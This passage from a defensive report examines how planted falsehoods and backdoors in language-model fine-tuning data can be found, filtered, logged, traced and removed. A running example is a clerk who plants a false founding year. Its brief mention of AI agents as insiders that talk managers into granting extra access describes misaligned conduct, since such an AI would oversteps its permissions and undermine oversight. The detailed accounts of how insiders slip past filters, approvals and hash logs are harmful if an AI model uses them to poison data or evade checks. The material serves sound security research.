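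Testers can spot a slant more easily if they put the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning and read the answers that changed. Many of the changes will be intended, and Yang and colleagues' vaccine results show that the original model can be a misleading baseline. A version fine-tuned on trusted data is therefore a better comparison, if the developer has one.

The comparison is weaker for obscure facts. Before fine-tuning, the shop's model may have answered "I don't know" when asked when Quillmere began. A change from that answer to "1987" looks like successful training. The testers have to check the year against a source that the suspected insider couldn't edit, which in this case rules out the shop's own catalogue.

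Tests should also run under the same conditions as the real service, including its system prompt, and repeat some questions with later dates. Somebody outside the data team should write the questions and keep the names they cover private, because a clerk who knows that the test covers only the 40 largest manufacturers can choose a smaller one.

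## Can reviewers and filters find planted examples before training?

A planted falsehood is hard to find by questioning the finished model, but it usually appears in plain words in the training data. Reviewers and filters catch crude planted examples, such as those that repeat an odd made-up word. They are much worse at catching examples that read like ordinary training data, and in a large dataset a reviewer may never open a planted example.

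### Review as a sampling problem

Suppose a dataset holds $N$ examples, $m$ of them planted. A reviewer reads $n$ examples at random and recognises a planted one with probability $r$. By the same reasoning as for random test prompts, the chance of at least one catch is approximately

$$P(\text{catch}) = 1-\left(1-\frac{r\,m}{N}\right)^{n}$$

If 100 of 20,000 examples are planted, a randomly chosen example has a 0.5% chance of being one of them. The chance that a random sample of 500 includes none is $0.995^{500}$, or about 8%, so a reviewer who reads the sample and recognises every planted example has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer recognises only one in ten, the chance falls to 22%. If 100 of a million examples are planted, even a reviewer who recognises all of them has only a 5% chance.

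| Size of dataset (100 planted) | Planted examples the reviewer recognises | Chance of a catch from reading 500 | Examples to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | All | 92% | 600 |
| 20,000 | One in ten | 22% | 6,000 |
| 1,000,000 | All | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | One in ten | 0.5% | 300,000 |

At a minute per example, reading 600 takes 10 hours and reading 30,000 takes 500.

The 22% figure is probably too high for a repeated falsehood, because it assumes that each planted example gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the error. A reviewer who knows when Quillmere Kettles was founded will spot the first wrong record, while one who doesn't will pass them all. If one reviewer in ten knows the date, a single reviewer has about a 9% chance of catching the falsehood, and reading more examples cannot raise that above 10%. Dividing the same 500 examples among ten reviewers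 raises the chance to about 20%. Giving a single reviewer a reliable list of founding dates brings it back towards 92%.

If a reviewer finds one of 100 planted examples and deletes only that record, the other 99 remain, which is enough for many of the backdoors in published experiments. Finding one is still useful because the team can then search the data for the same name, claim and contributor.

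### Which examples to read

Reviewers are much more likely to find planted examples if they sample only recent changes. Suppose a developer has already checked a dataset of a million examples, and 4,000 have changed since then, including all 100 planted ones. A reviewer who reads 500 of the changed examples at random and recognises one in ten planted examples has a 71% chance of catching at least one, compared with 0.5% for 500 drawn from the whole dataset. This only works if the earlier version had no planted examples and the developer knows what changed.

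Sampling each contributor's work separately saves little reading if every contributor is checked equally. If an annotator planted 100 of the 1,000 examples they wrote, reading 29 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding a planted one, however large the full dataset is. But checking 29 examples from each of 1,000 annotators means reading 29,000, almost as many as the 30,000 a random check of the whole dataset would need. Reviewers can read less by checking some contributors more than others, such as a new vendor or an annotator who suddenly writes a lot about one company. Reading one person's work together also makes repetition easier to see. Three mentions of Quillmere's founding year in a batch of 29 look odd, but they would attract no attention if they were split among three reviewers.

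Small, sensitive datasets should get the most complete review. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) point out in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuning sets often contain only thousands of examples. A hospital with 2,000 examples of drug advice could have a pharmacist read all of them in about 67 hours, at two minutes each. A million general conversations are too many to read in full, but a developer could still have people read every example about medicines or election candidates. Reviewers should also check random examples across all the data, because an insider who knows which records get a close look can change others.

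### How well people recognise tampering

The recognition rate $r$ matters as much as the amount of reading, but good measurements of it are rare. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, measured it for images. They recruited 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies, prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small labelled images, and tampered with 10% of the images in each set. Each annotator saw one set and judged whether each image was clean and matched its label.

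The annotators caught about 92% of the tampered items when only the label was wrong, and about 89% when both the label and the image had been changed. They missed more than 86% of the items that had a correct label and a subtly altered image, which is close to what guessing would achieve. They also flagged 9% of the untouched images.

A photograph with the wrong label is like a furious review marked as positive, because anybody can see the error. A false founding year is more like a subtly altered photograph, because nothing in the record looks out of place. The comparison is loose, since a reader can look up the year but can't look up the original photograph.

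False alarms would be a serious burden in a realistic dataset. If reviewers again flagged 92% of planted examples and 9% of clean ones in a set of 20,000 with 100 planted, they would flag 92 planted examples and about 1,800 clean ones. Only about one in 21 flagged examples would be planted.

A team can measure how often it recognizes planted examples. Banerjee and Aarne recommend canary testing, which means adding known bad samples to see whether the filters catch them. The same method would work for human reviewers, as long as somebody removes the samples before training. The kettle shop's samples should include plausible false dates as well as obvious nonsense, or the measured rate will be far too high.

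### What filters look for

The simplest filters compare how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference set, then flag examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried such a filter on a dataset with a crude backdoor, whose planted examples contained a made-up word. The filter caught every planted example and flagged no clean ones in that dataset, though it flagged 3.6% of the examples in a separate clean dataset.

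An ordinary name is harder to pick out because a kettle shop's data is full of brand names that are rare elsewhere. It is better to compare the dataset with its previous version. Only 7 of the roughly 52,000 examples in the Alpaca data that Yan and colleagues poisoned originally mentioned Joe Biden. Even their attack with 52 planted examples would have raised that number more than eightfold. Listing the names whose counts rose most would probably have exposed the attack with almost no effort.

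One-sided answers about a single name are another warning sign, and a language model can check for them or for poor answers in general. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every example in their poisoned datasets and kept only those above a set score, which cut each dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200. The table shows roughly how many of the 520 planted examples remained, calculated from their percentages.

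| Planted slant | Planted examples left | Share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| Against OpenAI | 3 | 0.03% |
| For OpenAI | 12 | 0.13% |
| Against Biden | 14 | 0.15% |
| Against abortion | 64 | 0.70% |
| For abortion | 83 | 0.90% |
| For Biden | 106 | 1.14% |

Deleting the same number of examples at random would have left about 92 planted ones. So the filter was very good at finding attacks on OpenAI and Biden, but no better than chance at finding praise for Biden. It still weakened the effect of the praise, because it deleted more than four-fifths of all the examples. Yan and colleagues expected planted answers to get low quality scores because they don't quite fit the questions, but this was evidently less true of the praise.

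Asking a language model to look for suspicious content can work better. Draganov and colleagues had a model read 1,000 examples and list suspicious themes, then remove the examples that matched. This caught every planted example in the crude backdoor dataset but also flagged 6% of the clean ones. An AI agent can also examine the dataset and the fine-tuned model together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent that read the dataset and questioned the model caught about half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Because the agent needs the fine-tuned model, it can only find the problem after training, when there is still time to stop a release.

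Checking claims against a trusted source is the most direct way to find a false fact. The kettle shop could extract every founding year from its 10,050 examples and group the years by manufacturer. With 40 manufacturers, a reviewer could compare the list with a company register in an hour or two. If the shop's unpoisoned examples give Quillmere's founding year, the list would show both 1962 and 1987, and the reviewer would see the conflict even without the register. This check can't find a slant made of true statements, and it would pass the bushfire passages in which Tian and Rizoiu kept the correct number but changed the wording.

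Statistical filters flag examples that differ from the rest, so reviewers can use them without knowing what the attacker wants. Furukawa and Oprea tested three of them on 5,040 clean mathematics examples and 100 planted ones, running each filter on the questions, the answers and both together. Five of the nine tests found no planted examples. The best test caught 39% of them, and 37% of what it flagged was planted. A language model that judged each example's relevance and safety caught only 4%, and less than 2% of what it flagged was planted, about the same as picking at random. These planted examples were meant to make the model leak other people's training data, so the rates for misinformation could differ.

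Even the 39% filter could help reveal that the data had been poisoned. It flagged about 100 examples, of which about 38 were planted. A reviewer who read all of them, with an independent one-in-ten chance of recognising each planted example, would have a 98% chance of catching at least one. Reading 100 examples at random would give about an 18% chance. The filter would be a poor way to clean the data, since about 60 planted examples would remain.

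*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports that two filters that treat surprising text as suspicious caught few planted examples when allowed to flag up to 5% of clean ones. One filter used a model that had already trained on the poisoned data for two passes, which made the planted answers easier for it to predict than the clean ones. Flagging unusually predictable examples might have worked in this case, but a defender would have to know whether to look for predictable or surprising ones.

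### The cost of false alarms

A filter can flag clean examples as well as planted ones. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that removed 5% of a clean dataset. Suppose a text filter catches every planted example and also flags 5% of clean ones. If 100 of 20,000 examples are planted, it flags about 1,100, of which 9% are planted. If 100 of a million are planted, it flags about 50,000, of which only 0.2% are planted.

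Whether this matters depends on what the team does with the flagged examples. Deleting 5% of the data may do little harm, unless the filter mostly removes a rare but important kind of example, such as questions about an uncommon disease. Treating the contributors of 50,000 flagged examples as suspects would be unreasonable. A flag should lead to a closer review of the record, and only a pattern of confirmed false records should lead to questions about a contributor.

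### Starting from a few verified examples

A team that has confirmed a few planted examples can use them to find others. In *SAGE* (October 2026), Han, Atefi and colleagues developed a method that does this for images. It needs only 22 verified images from the dataset: two clean ones from each of ten categories and two that an expert has confirmed as planted.

SAGE first trains a separate model to turn each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It then compares every unverified image $i$ with each verified image $j$ and calculates a score:

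$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a planted image and 0 for a clean one, $\text{sim}(i,j)$ measures how similar images $i$ and $j$ are, and $\tau$ sets how much more the closest matches count. The score is a weighted vote, and SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on 50,000 images, 500 of them planted to make a model misclassify one chosen picture. On average, it found at least 480 of the planted images. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were clean. The attack success rate was 5% or less with SAGE, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence.

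The results were weaker in other tests. Four backdoor attacks that had succeeded about 90% to 94% of the time still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after cleaning. On a dataset with 200 categories, SAGE found only 126 of 250 planted images, though this reduced attack success from 30% to 10%.

The verified clean examples have to cover every category. When Han and colleagues chose them at random, SAGE removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. The verified set also has to be free of poisoned examples. Zeng and colleagues tested a different detector that relied on 100 trusted images, and its catch rate fell from 99.95% to 3% when one of those images was poisoned. Han and colleagues didn't test SAGE with a mistake in its clean set.

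SAGE has been tested only on images, so its results are weak evidence of how well a similar method would work on text. The kettle shop wouldn't need a text version, because once somebody confirms that two Quillmere records are false, they can find the rest by searching for the name. A text version would be more useful against slanted drug advice when the planted examples have no single word in common.

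### How much gets past a very good filter?

Banerjee and Aarne argue that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poisoned data to compromise a model. They start from the 250 documents that created a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and assume 1,150 tokens per document, or about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of planted text, the attacker has to submit a thousand times as much:

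$$\frac{287{,}000}{1-0.999} = 287 \text{ million tokens}$$

For a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, the poisoned data would make up only 0.00029% of the training data. If a filter removes 99% of the poisoned data, the attacker needs about 29 million tokens.

The token count is a minor problem. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens per planted document, which raises the first result to 420 million. A bigger uncertainty is whether 250 documents would be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any they tested.

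The calculation also assumes that each planted document has the same independent chance of getting through. Real filters tend to catch nearly all of one kind of planted example and very few of another, so an average catch rate of 99.9% is a poor guide to how many examples from a particular attack would get through. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that they also assume the filter never removes clean text. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would discard a trillion tokens.

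The tiny percentage also hides how much work the attacker has to do. To get 250 documents past a 99.9% filter, the attacker must submit 250,000. That may be possible on the public web, but it is a great deal for one insider. If a fine-tuning attack needs 100 planted examples to get through and an annotator writes 20 a day, the same arithmetic gives:

| Planted examples the filter catches | Examples the annotator must submit | Working days |
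|---|---|---|
| 39% | 164 | 8 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 50 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 500 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 5,000 |

Nobody has shown a filter that catches 99% of subtle misinformation. Such a filter would be a strong defence against a lone annotator, who would have to submit about 10,000 planted examples to get 100 past it, especially since the 9,900 it caught would all come from the same person.

Removing some of the planted examples usually weakens an attack, but not always. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a model trained only on 15,000 planted examples never showed the planted behaviour, while one trained on 2,500 planted examples among 97,500 clean ones showed it 92% of the time, in a single run. A filter that removes only some of the planted examples from a heavily poisoned dataset could therefore strengthen the attack. This risk arises mainly when a vendor supplies the whole dataset, because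 further dilution weakened the effect when planted examples were already few.

### What the text can't show

Filters can miss planted data even when they are given exact details of what to look for. Draganov and colleagues showed this with the attack that gives *Phantom Transfer* its name, mostly using datasets made up entirely of planted examples. Banerjee and Aarne also cite *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and colleagues (December 2025), as showing that a model can learn a trigger and a harmful behaviour that never appear explicitly in its training data. Draganov and colleagues' language-model filter caught all the planted examples in two datasets from that paper, but only when given a detailed description of the attack, which a real defender would rarely have.

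Provenance records help with these cases because they don't depend on how suspicious the text looks. If a team learns that a vendor or an account is untrustworthy, it can remove everything from that source, including examples that no reviewer would question. Reviewers can also sample by change or by contributor, provided the insider can't alter the records. At the kettle shop, a record of who edited what could narrow the search from 10,050 examples to the few dozen that one clerk changed.

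## What do access limits, approval of changes and logs achieve?

Developers can limit who may edit the fine-tuning data, require a second person to approve each change, and log who made it. The log is useful only if it is kept and the insider can't rewrite it. These controls stop some people from planting false examples and make others easier to trace. None of them establishes whether an example is true, so a falsehood that a reviewer has approved can pass every later check.

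### What each control prevents

Banerjee and Aarne recommend most of the technical controls in this table for protecting training data. The last column is a judgement about who could defeat each control in principle.

| Control | What it prevents | What it only records or reveals | Who can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege access (only the permissions a job requires) | Edits outside a person's own work | Nothing | Anyone whose job covers the right records, or whoever grants permissions |
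| Separate roles for writing and approving | People approving their own edits | Nothing | One person with two accounts |
| Two-person approval | Some changes by a person acting alone | Who approved each change | Two people working together, an author whose approver can't judge the claim, or an executive who can override the rule |
| Versioned datasets | Permanent loss of earlier data | What changed between versions | Anyone who can delete old versions, or who planted examples before the oldest one |
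| Hashes | Nothing | That a file has changed | Anyone who changes the file before the first hash, or can replace the stored hash |
| Append-only storage | Edits and deletions of stored records | New additions | Anyone who enters a falsehood at the start |
| Transformation logs | Nothing | Which scripts changed the data | An engineer who controls both the script and the log |
| Provenance records | Nothing | Where each example came from | Whoever fills in the origin |
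| Supplier checks | Use of some badly documented data | Changes made during delivery | The supplier's own staff |
| Known-bad samples | Nothing | A filter that no longer works | Anyone who knows the samples |
| Personnel measures | Some risky hires and some attempts | Warning signs | Someone with a clean record who hides their intentions |

Access limits work best against people who handle a small part of the data. If one in 1,000 of the kettle shop's examples concerns Quillmere, a contractor who edits 20 randomly assigned examples a day will see about five of them in a working year, far fewer than the few dozen that successful attacks have usually needed. The limit fails if contractors can choose their tasks or add examples on any subject.

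Permissions also tend to accumulate because employees keep their old access when they change roles. Martin and Mercer (2025) describe this "privilege creep" in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on insider risk, and warn that a determined insider can usually find a way around access controls.

Two-person approval is stronger when the author can't choose the approver. If the shop assigns each edit at random to one of 30 reviewers, an author with one accomplice among them will have about 48 of 50 planted edits reviewed by someone else. Those reviewers may not know the right year, so requiring a source for every changed fact would probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

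Hashes reveal a change only when somebody compares them, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend recalculating them periodically. They also recommend write-once storage, where nobody can alter a file after saving it, and extra copies in other places. An administrator could leave the protected copy alone and point the training code at a different one, so the training system should check the hash of the data it loads.

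Cleaning scripts complicate hash checks because they legitimately change the data after people have approved it. The hash will differ whether a script only repaired broken tags or also changed 50 founding years. A useful log identifies the exact script, its input and its output, so that an auditor can rerun the script and compare hashes. If the script uses a language model to rewrite answers, the wording may vary each time, so the team has to keep the output and review it as new data.

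Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model produced each AI-written example. One reason is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from text that seems unrelated to that trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, so the record shows which examples carry the risk. The record can be wrong, since a contractor can paste in a chatbot's answer and label it as their own.

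Suppliers can send a hash with each batch so that the developer can confirm nobody altered it on the way. This check can't detect anything the supplier's staff did to the data before the hash was computed. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping auditable records of everyone who handled the data, but think suppliers need better methods for proving that their data is sound. Public datasets can be poorly documented too. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites the Data Provenance Initiative, which found licensing and attribution problems across widely used collections.

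Known-bad samples can also reveal sabotage of the filters. For example, an insider might replace a good filter with a worse one, which would show up when a sample that used to be blocked gets through. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend giving different filtering stages to separate teams, so that an insider can't learn how the whole system works. They acknowledge that this slows the work, may produce worse filters and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

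Martin and Mercer describe personnel measures that start before a person has access, with checks on identity, work history and criminal records, and continue afterwards with monitoring and a confidential way for colleagues to report concerns. The later measures probably matter more, because most known insiders turned against their organisation after joining it. Colleagues may well notice a grievance like the one ByteDance attributed to its intern.

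The evidence that these measures work is thin. Martin and Mercer favour them, but say that many established practices have little empirical support and that practitioners still lack reliable signs that someone is becoming an insider threat. Contractors are especially hard to assess. Martin and Mercer note that the people who fine-tune models are often poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown.

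### From an edit to a trained model

Suppose the shop pays a contractor to tidy its existing examples, and the contractor changes Quillmere's founding year from 1962 to 1987 in record 4112. The shop's log might then contain these entries, with the hashes shortened.

| Event | Person or agent | Time | Old hash | New hash | Reason | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit record 4112 | Contractor 17 | 3 March, 10:42 | a41f | 7c09 | Corrected year from brochure | Pending |
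| Approve edit | Reviewer 3 | 3 March, 15:10 | 7c09 | 7c09 | Grammar and format correct | Reviewer 3 |
| Freeze dataset version 12 | Data service | 5 March, 09:00 | e2b8 | 91d4 | March update | Data manager |
| Train model on dataset 91d4 | Training service, started by Engineer 5 | 6 March, 20:30 | 5f3a (starting model) | c67e (trained model) | March update | Operations manager |

Several of these fields come from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which proposes a common format for such logs. In that format, each entry also has a hash that links it to the previous entry. These linking hashes protect the log, while the hashes in the table identify versions of the data and the model.

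If a customer complains in April, an auditor can hash the model in service, find that hash, c67e, in the log and see that the model was trained on version 12. The auditor then hashes the stored copy of version 12 to confirm that it is unchanged, searches it for Quillmere and traces record 4112 to the contractor's account. A search for that account's other edits may turn up 49 more records with the wrong year. The auditor can see the old text only if the shop kept earlier versions, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash.

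*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a similar ledger for training. An auditor recalculates the dataset's hash, follows the chain of entries, checks the starting and final models, and confirms that the recorded test results agree with the ledger. The dataset hash is calculated from document IDs, so it would reveal an edited document only if its ID depends on its text.

These checks would work well against an engineer who changed the year on 6 March, after the freeze. The data loaded for training would no longer have the hash 91d4, and the training system could stop the run. But the hashes show only that the shop trained on the dataset it approved. They all match despite the contractor's edit, because the false year was already in the record when Reviewer 3 approved it.

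The reviewer's reason is the most revealing field in this log. Reviewer 3 checked the grammar and format, so apparently nobody checked the year.

### Deterrence, investigation and rollback

A contractor who knows that every edit is traceable may decide not to poison the data. Martin and Mercer recommend making people who are considering an insider attack believe they are likely to be caught, but the effect on people who edit training data is unknown. Ojewale and colleagues leave testing whether audit trails change behaviour to future field experiments.

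Logs can help an investigator distinguish a mistake from sabotage. A batch of 50 edits that all cite the same smudged brochure looks like a clerk's error. Fifty edits spread over six weeks, all about Quillmere and each with a different reason, look much more suspicious, though neither pattern is proof.

Ojewale and colleagues also point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. The shop's log therefore can't show that the contractor's edits caused the assistant to give the wrong year. The shop could test this by restoring the 50 records and training the model again.

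The most dependable benefit is the ability to undo changes. If the contractor edited 900 records, the shop can restore those 900 and keep everybody else's work. Without a log, it would have to check all its examples or return to an old version and lose every later improvement. The shop can also use the log to find every model trained on an affected version. Restoring the data doesn't repair those models, but repeating a fine-tuning run on 10,000 examples takes fairly little compute.

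### Cost, privacy and control of the log

Approval requires far more resources than logging. At one minute per change, reviewing 4,000 changes takes 67 hours of staff time, and requiring a second reviewer doubles that. A million log entries of 500 bytes each need only half a gigabyte of storage.

The shop could save time by requiring a second approval only when an edit changes a name, number or date. Software should identify these edits by comparing the old and new text, because a dishonest contractor could describe a new founding year as a spelling correction.

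Some controls are impractical for routine use. Banerjee and Aarne say that a complete history of a model might require a snapshot at every training step, which would probably create a major storage problem. At two bytes per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 snapshots would take up 14 terabytes. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that many of their proposals slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

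Shared accounts remove much of a log's value. If five clerks use one password, an investigator can't tell from the log which of them made a change, and each can blame the others. The remedy is individual accounts with physical security keys, which also make a stolen password less useful.

Administrators who control the log are a harder problem. In Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software, each entry's hash depends on the entry before it:

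$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's hash and $H$ is the hash function. If someone alters entry 40, its contents no longer match its hash, and an auditor can detect the change. But an administrator who can rewrite the whole file can recalculate every hash from entry 40 onwards. Deleting the last ten entries also leaves a valid chain.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest digital signatures and outside timestamping services as stronger protection. If the shop sends its latest hash to an outside auditor every evening, an administrator can secretly rewrite only the entries made since it last sent one. The administrator could still write a false entry in the first place.

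An executive may order an exception to the rules. Ojewale and colleagues propose logging each waiver with its owner, reason and scope, which wouldn't stop the executive but would leave a record.

Privacy law can make it harder to analyse hospital data. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which paid patients recite false histories. A hospital would have to compare visits across many patients to find the pattern, and the US health privacy rules (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation put conditions on such comparisons. Abtahi and colleagues say most institutions avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules.

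They regard these as practical difficulties that hospitals can overcome, since both sets of rules allow some processing for healthcare operations or security. This is their own interpretation, and they advise hospitals to consult lawyers.

Tracing an employee's edits should be easier to justify than comparing patients' visits, because the log can hold an account name, a time and a hash without any medical text. An investigator would still have to open some patient records to judge whether the edits were false. The log also shows how employees work. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using it to justify surveillance, and recommend keeping personal content to a minimum and recording who reads the log.

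Automated agents can make a log misleading. If an engineer's agent changes 2,000 records under the engineer's account, an investigator can't tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent chose the changes. Each agent should have its own account with limited permissions, and the log should record its model version, its instructions and the person responsible. Martin and Mercer argue that AI systems can themselves be insiders, and might gain extra access by persuading a manager that a task requires it.

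Agents can also defeat two-person approval. An engineer who uses one agent to edit the data and another to approve the edit is still acting alone, so an agent's approval shouldn't count as the second person's.

### Did the logged data produce the model?

The final entry in the shop's log links dataset 91d4 to model c67e. An engineer who controls the training machine could load 50 extra examples and still write that entry. Both hashes would match their files, but the entry would be false because the model was also trained on examples outside the dataset.

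Zingg and colleagues conclude that outsiders currently have no practical way to prove that a model's published weights came from its published data and code. Retraining the model is expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights, because the process isn't exactly repeatable. Zero-knowledge proofs could verify the training without revealing the data, but Zingg and colleagues consider them too expensive. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, reports that researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs.

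Attested training is more promising for fine-tuning. The developer runs the training in a protected part of the hardware, which hashes the code and signs the hash with a key certified by the manufacturer. The code also records hashes of the data it uses and the weights it produces. Anyone with the data, code and weights can then check them against the signed report.

Zingg and colleagues note that this shifts trust to the hardware maker, and that the method has proved practical only for fine-tuning and for small models. That limitation matters less when the concern is poisoned fine-tuning data.

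*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes another method, tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At each training step, the software records fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after. It then repeats a random 1% of the steps to check that the declared data gives the recorded result. The software almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in amounts large enough to poison a model. Training the largest model took at most 19% longer.

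A 1% check would be much weaker for a short fine-tuning run. If repeating a step always exposes undeclared data in it, the chance of catching at least one of $k$ affected steps is

$$P(\text{catch}) = 1-(1-0.01)^k$$

This gives 95% for 300 affected steps but only 6% for six. If the shop's model trains on 32 examples at a time, an engineer could fit 50 extra examples into two steps per pass, or six steps over three passes through the data. That might weaken the attack, since Souly and colleagues had the most success when they spread planted examples evenly. The shop could also repeat every step, because the run has only about 940.

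Liu and Sharma's practical version relies on a disguised program that signs the records. They assume that the person running the training can't forge, copy or modify the program, but an insider with full control of the machine would have a strong incentive to try.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for data owners to check whether a model trained on particular documents. The method hides invisible characters in the documents so that the model learns to give a set reply to a set cue, which is in effect a harmless backdoor. It worked when marked documents made up as little as 0.25% of the fine-tuning data. The shop could use it to confirm that the model trained on the approved records, but it would not show whether someone had added 50 more.

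A company checking its own small model can take a simpler approach: repeat the fine-tuning on the approved dataset, using a machine the suspect can't control, and ask both models about Quillmere. If the new model gives 1962 and the released one gives 1987, something other than the approved data probably caused the error. If both give 1987, the falsehood is probably in the approved data, and no proof about the training process would have exposed it.

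### Three levels of pipeline security

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) sorts AI companies' defences into three levels.

| Level | Prevents swaps of widely deployed models | Audits the trained model | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Not reliably | Yes | No |

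The source is labelled a rough research note. Its author suspects that the leading AI companies are at Plan C, but gives no evidence for this. The author also thinks it is more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time data poisoning could be catastrophic, because more capable AI could speed up the necessary engineering.

Forethought's main concern is a powerful insider, a foreign state or an AI system that makes a model secretly loyal to somebody. Under Plan C, such an attacker might find it easier to replace the released model than to poison its training data, so better data logs alone wouldn't protect much against them. A contractor who can edit only training examples can't replace the model. Tracking the data would make that contractor's edits easier to find, even at a company that hasn't secured its released models. None of the three plans combines data tracking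 with unsecured released models.

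## Can a hidden trigger be found and removed after training?

Auditors can sometimes find a hidden trigger, mostly in small models and when the trigger produces a fixed response. Nobody appears to have shown a tool that reliably finds a false fact tied to an ordinary name. Removing a backdoor without knowing what it does is even harder, so the most reliable remedy is to return to a model saved before the suspect data was used and retrain it without that data.

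### What the searcher doesn't know

An auditor with a finished model usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does. Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical as triggers get longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces and 150 prompts for each candidate, testing every two-piece trigger would require the model to generate 375 billion answers.

The auditor also has to recognise a bad answer. Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim, because countless harmless inputs also change a model's behaviour. An instruction to reply in Spanish, for example, works much as a trigger does. They are right that somebody has to decide which inputs are harmful, but this can wait until after the search, since some methods look for unusual inputs first and leave a person to judge them.

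| Method | Access it needs | What it looks for | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit | Permission to question the model | Bad answers | Triggers that nobody thinks of including |
| Trigger reconstruction | The model files | Memorised text that changes the model's behaviour | Triggers with varied responses |
| Activation probe | The model files and some example prompts | Internal signals that accompany bad behaviour | Triggers that nobody uses while the probe is running |
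| Comparison with a trusted model | The model files and a clean model, ideally the one before fine-tuning | Changes that honest fine-tuning doesn't explain | Backdoors built to resist the comparison |

### Behavioural audits

*ToxScreen* (2026), by Hughes, Xing and colleagues, is the largest test of searches for hidden triggers. It covers about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The searcher knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for and could read the weights, but had no training data and no clean version of the model.

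In the simplest search, the researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random word-pieces. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the trigger was always on the list. Someone searching for an unknown trigger could try every individual word-piece in a vocabulary, but not every phrase.

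Many high-scoring candidates were not the real trigger. In one poisoned Llama model, a typical random word-piece made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues treat this general weakness as a warning sign in itself, though poisoning that only teaches a false founding year probably wouldn't cause it.

The team also tried programs that use the model's gradients to construct prompts that produce the bad behaviour. These found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A more elaborate method measures how sharply a candidate trigger disturbs the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals. Hughes and colleagues report in their post that this method recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

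In one attack, which resembles the Quillmere case, the trigger was a famous businessman's name and the planted behaviour was hostility towards him. Depending on the model, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, compared with 3% or less of the answers to other questions. Hughes and colleagues call this the stealthiest attack in their collection, because someone who doesn't suspect the target won't find it by searching through single word-pieces. An audit that goes through a list of famous people could still find it.

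Some triggers also spread to related names. The researchers trained one Llama model to stop refusing requests that contained various phrases for Joe Biden, and phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama then had the same effect up to 97% of the time. An auditor could have found that backdoor by testing any of the three names. Auditors can't count on triggers spreading this way, since the slant that Yan and colleagues planted against Biden barely affected what the model said about Kamala Harris.

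Asking a model whether anyone has tampered with it also works sometimes. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which altered models' output revealed the changes when they were asked the right questions. This is unlikely to help the kettle shop, because training on 50 wrong dates wouldn't teach a model that somebody had planted them.

### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

Backdoored models tend to memorise planted examples. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this tendency to build a four-step scanner that doesn't have to guess the trigger from the whole vocabulary.

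1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often reproduces pieces of its training data.
2. It searches this text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal behaviour changes.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without the ten most suspicious strings, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

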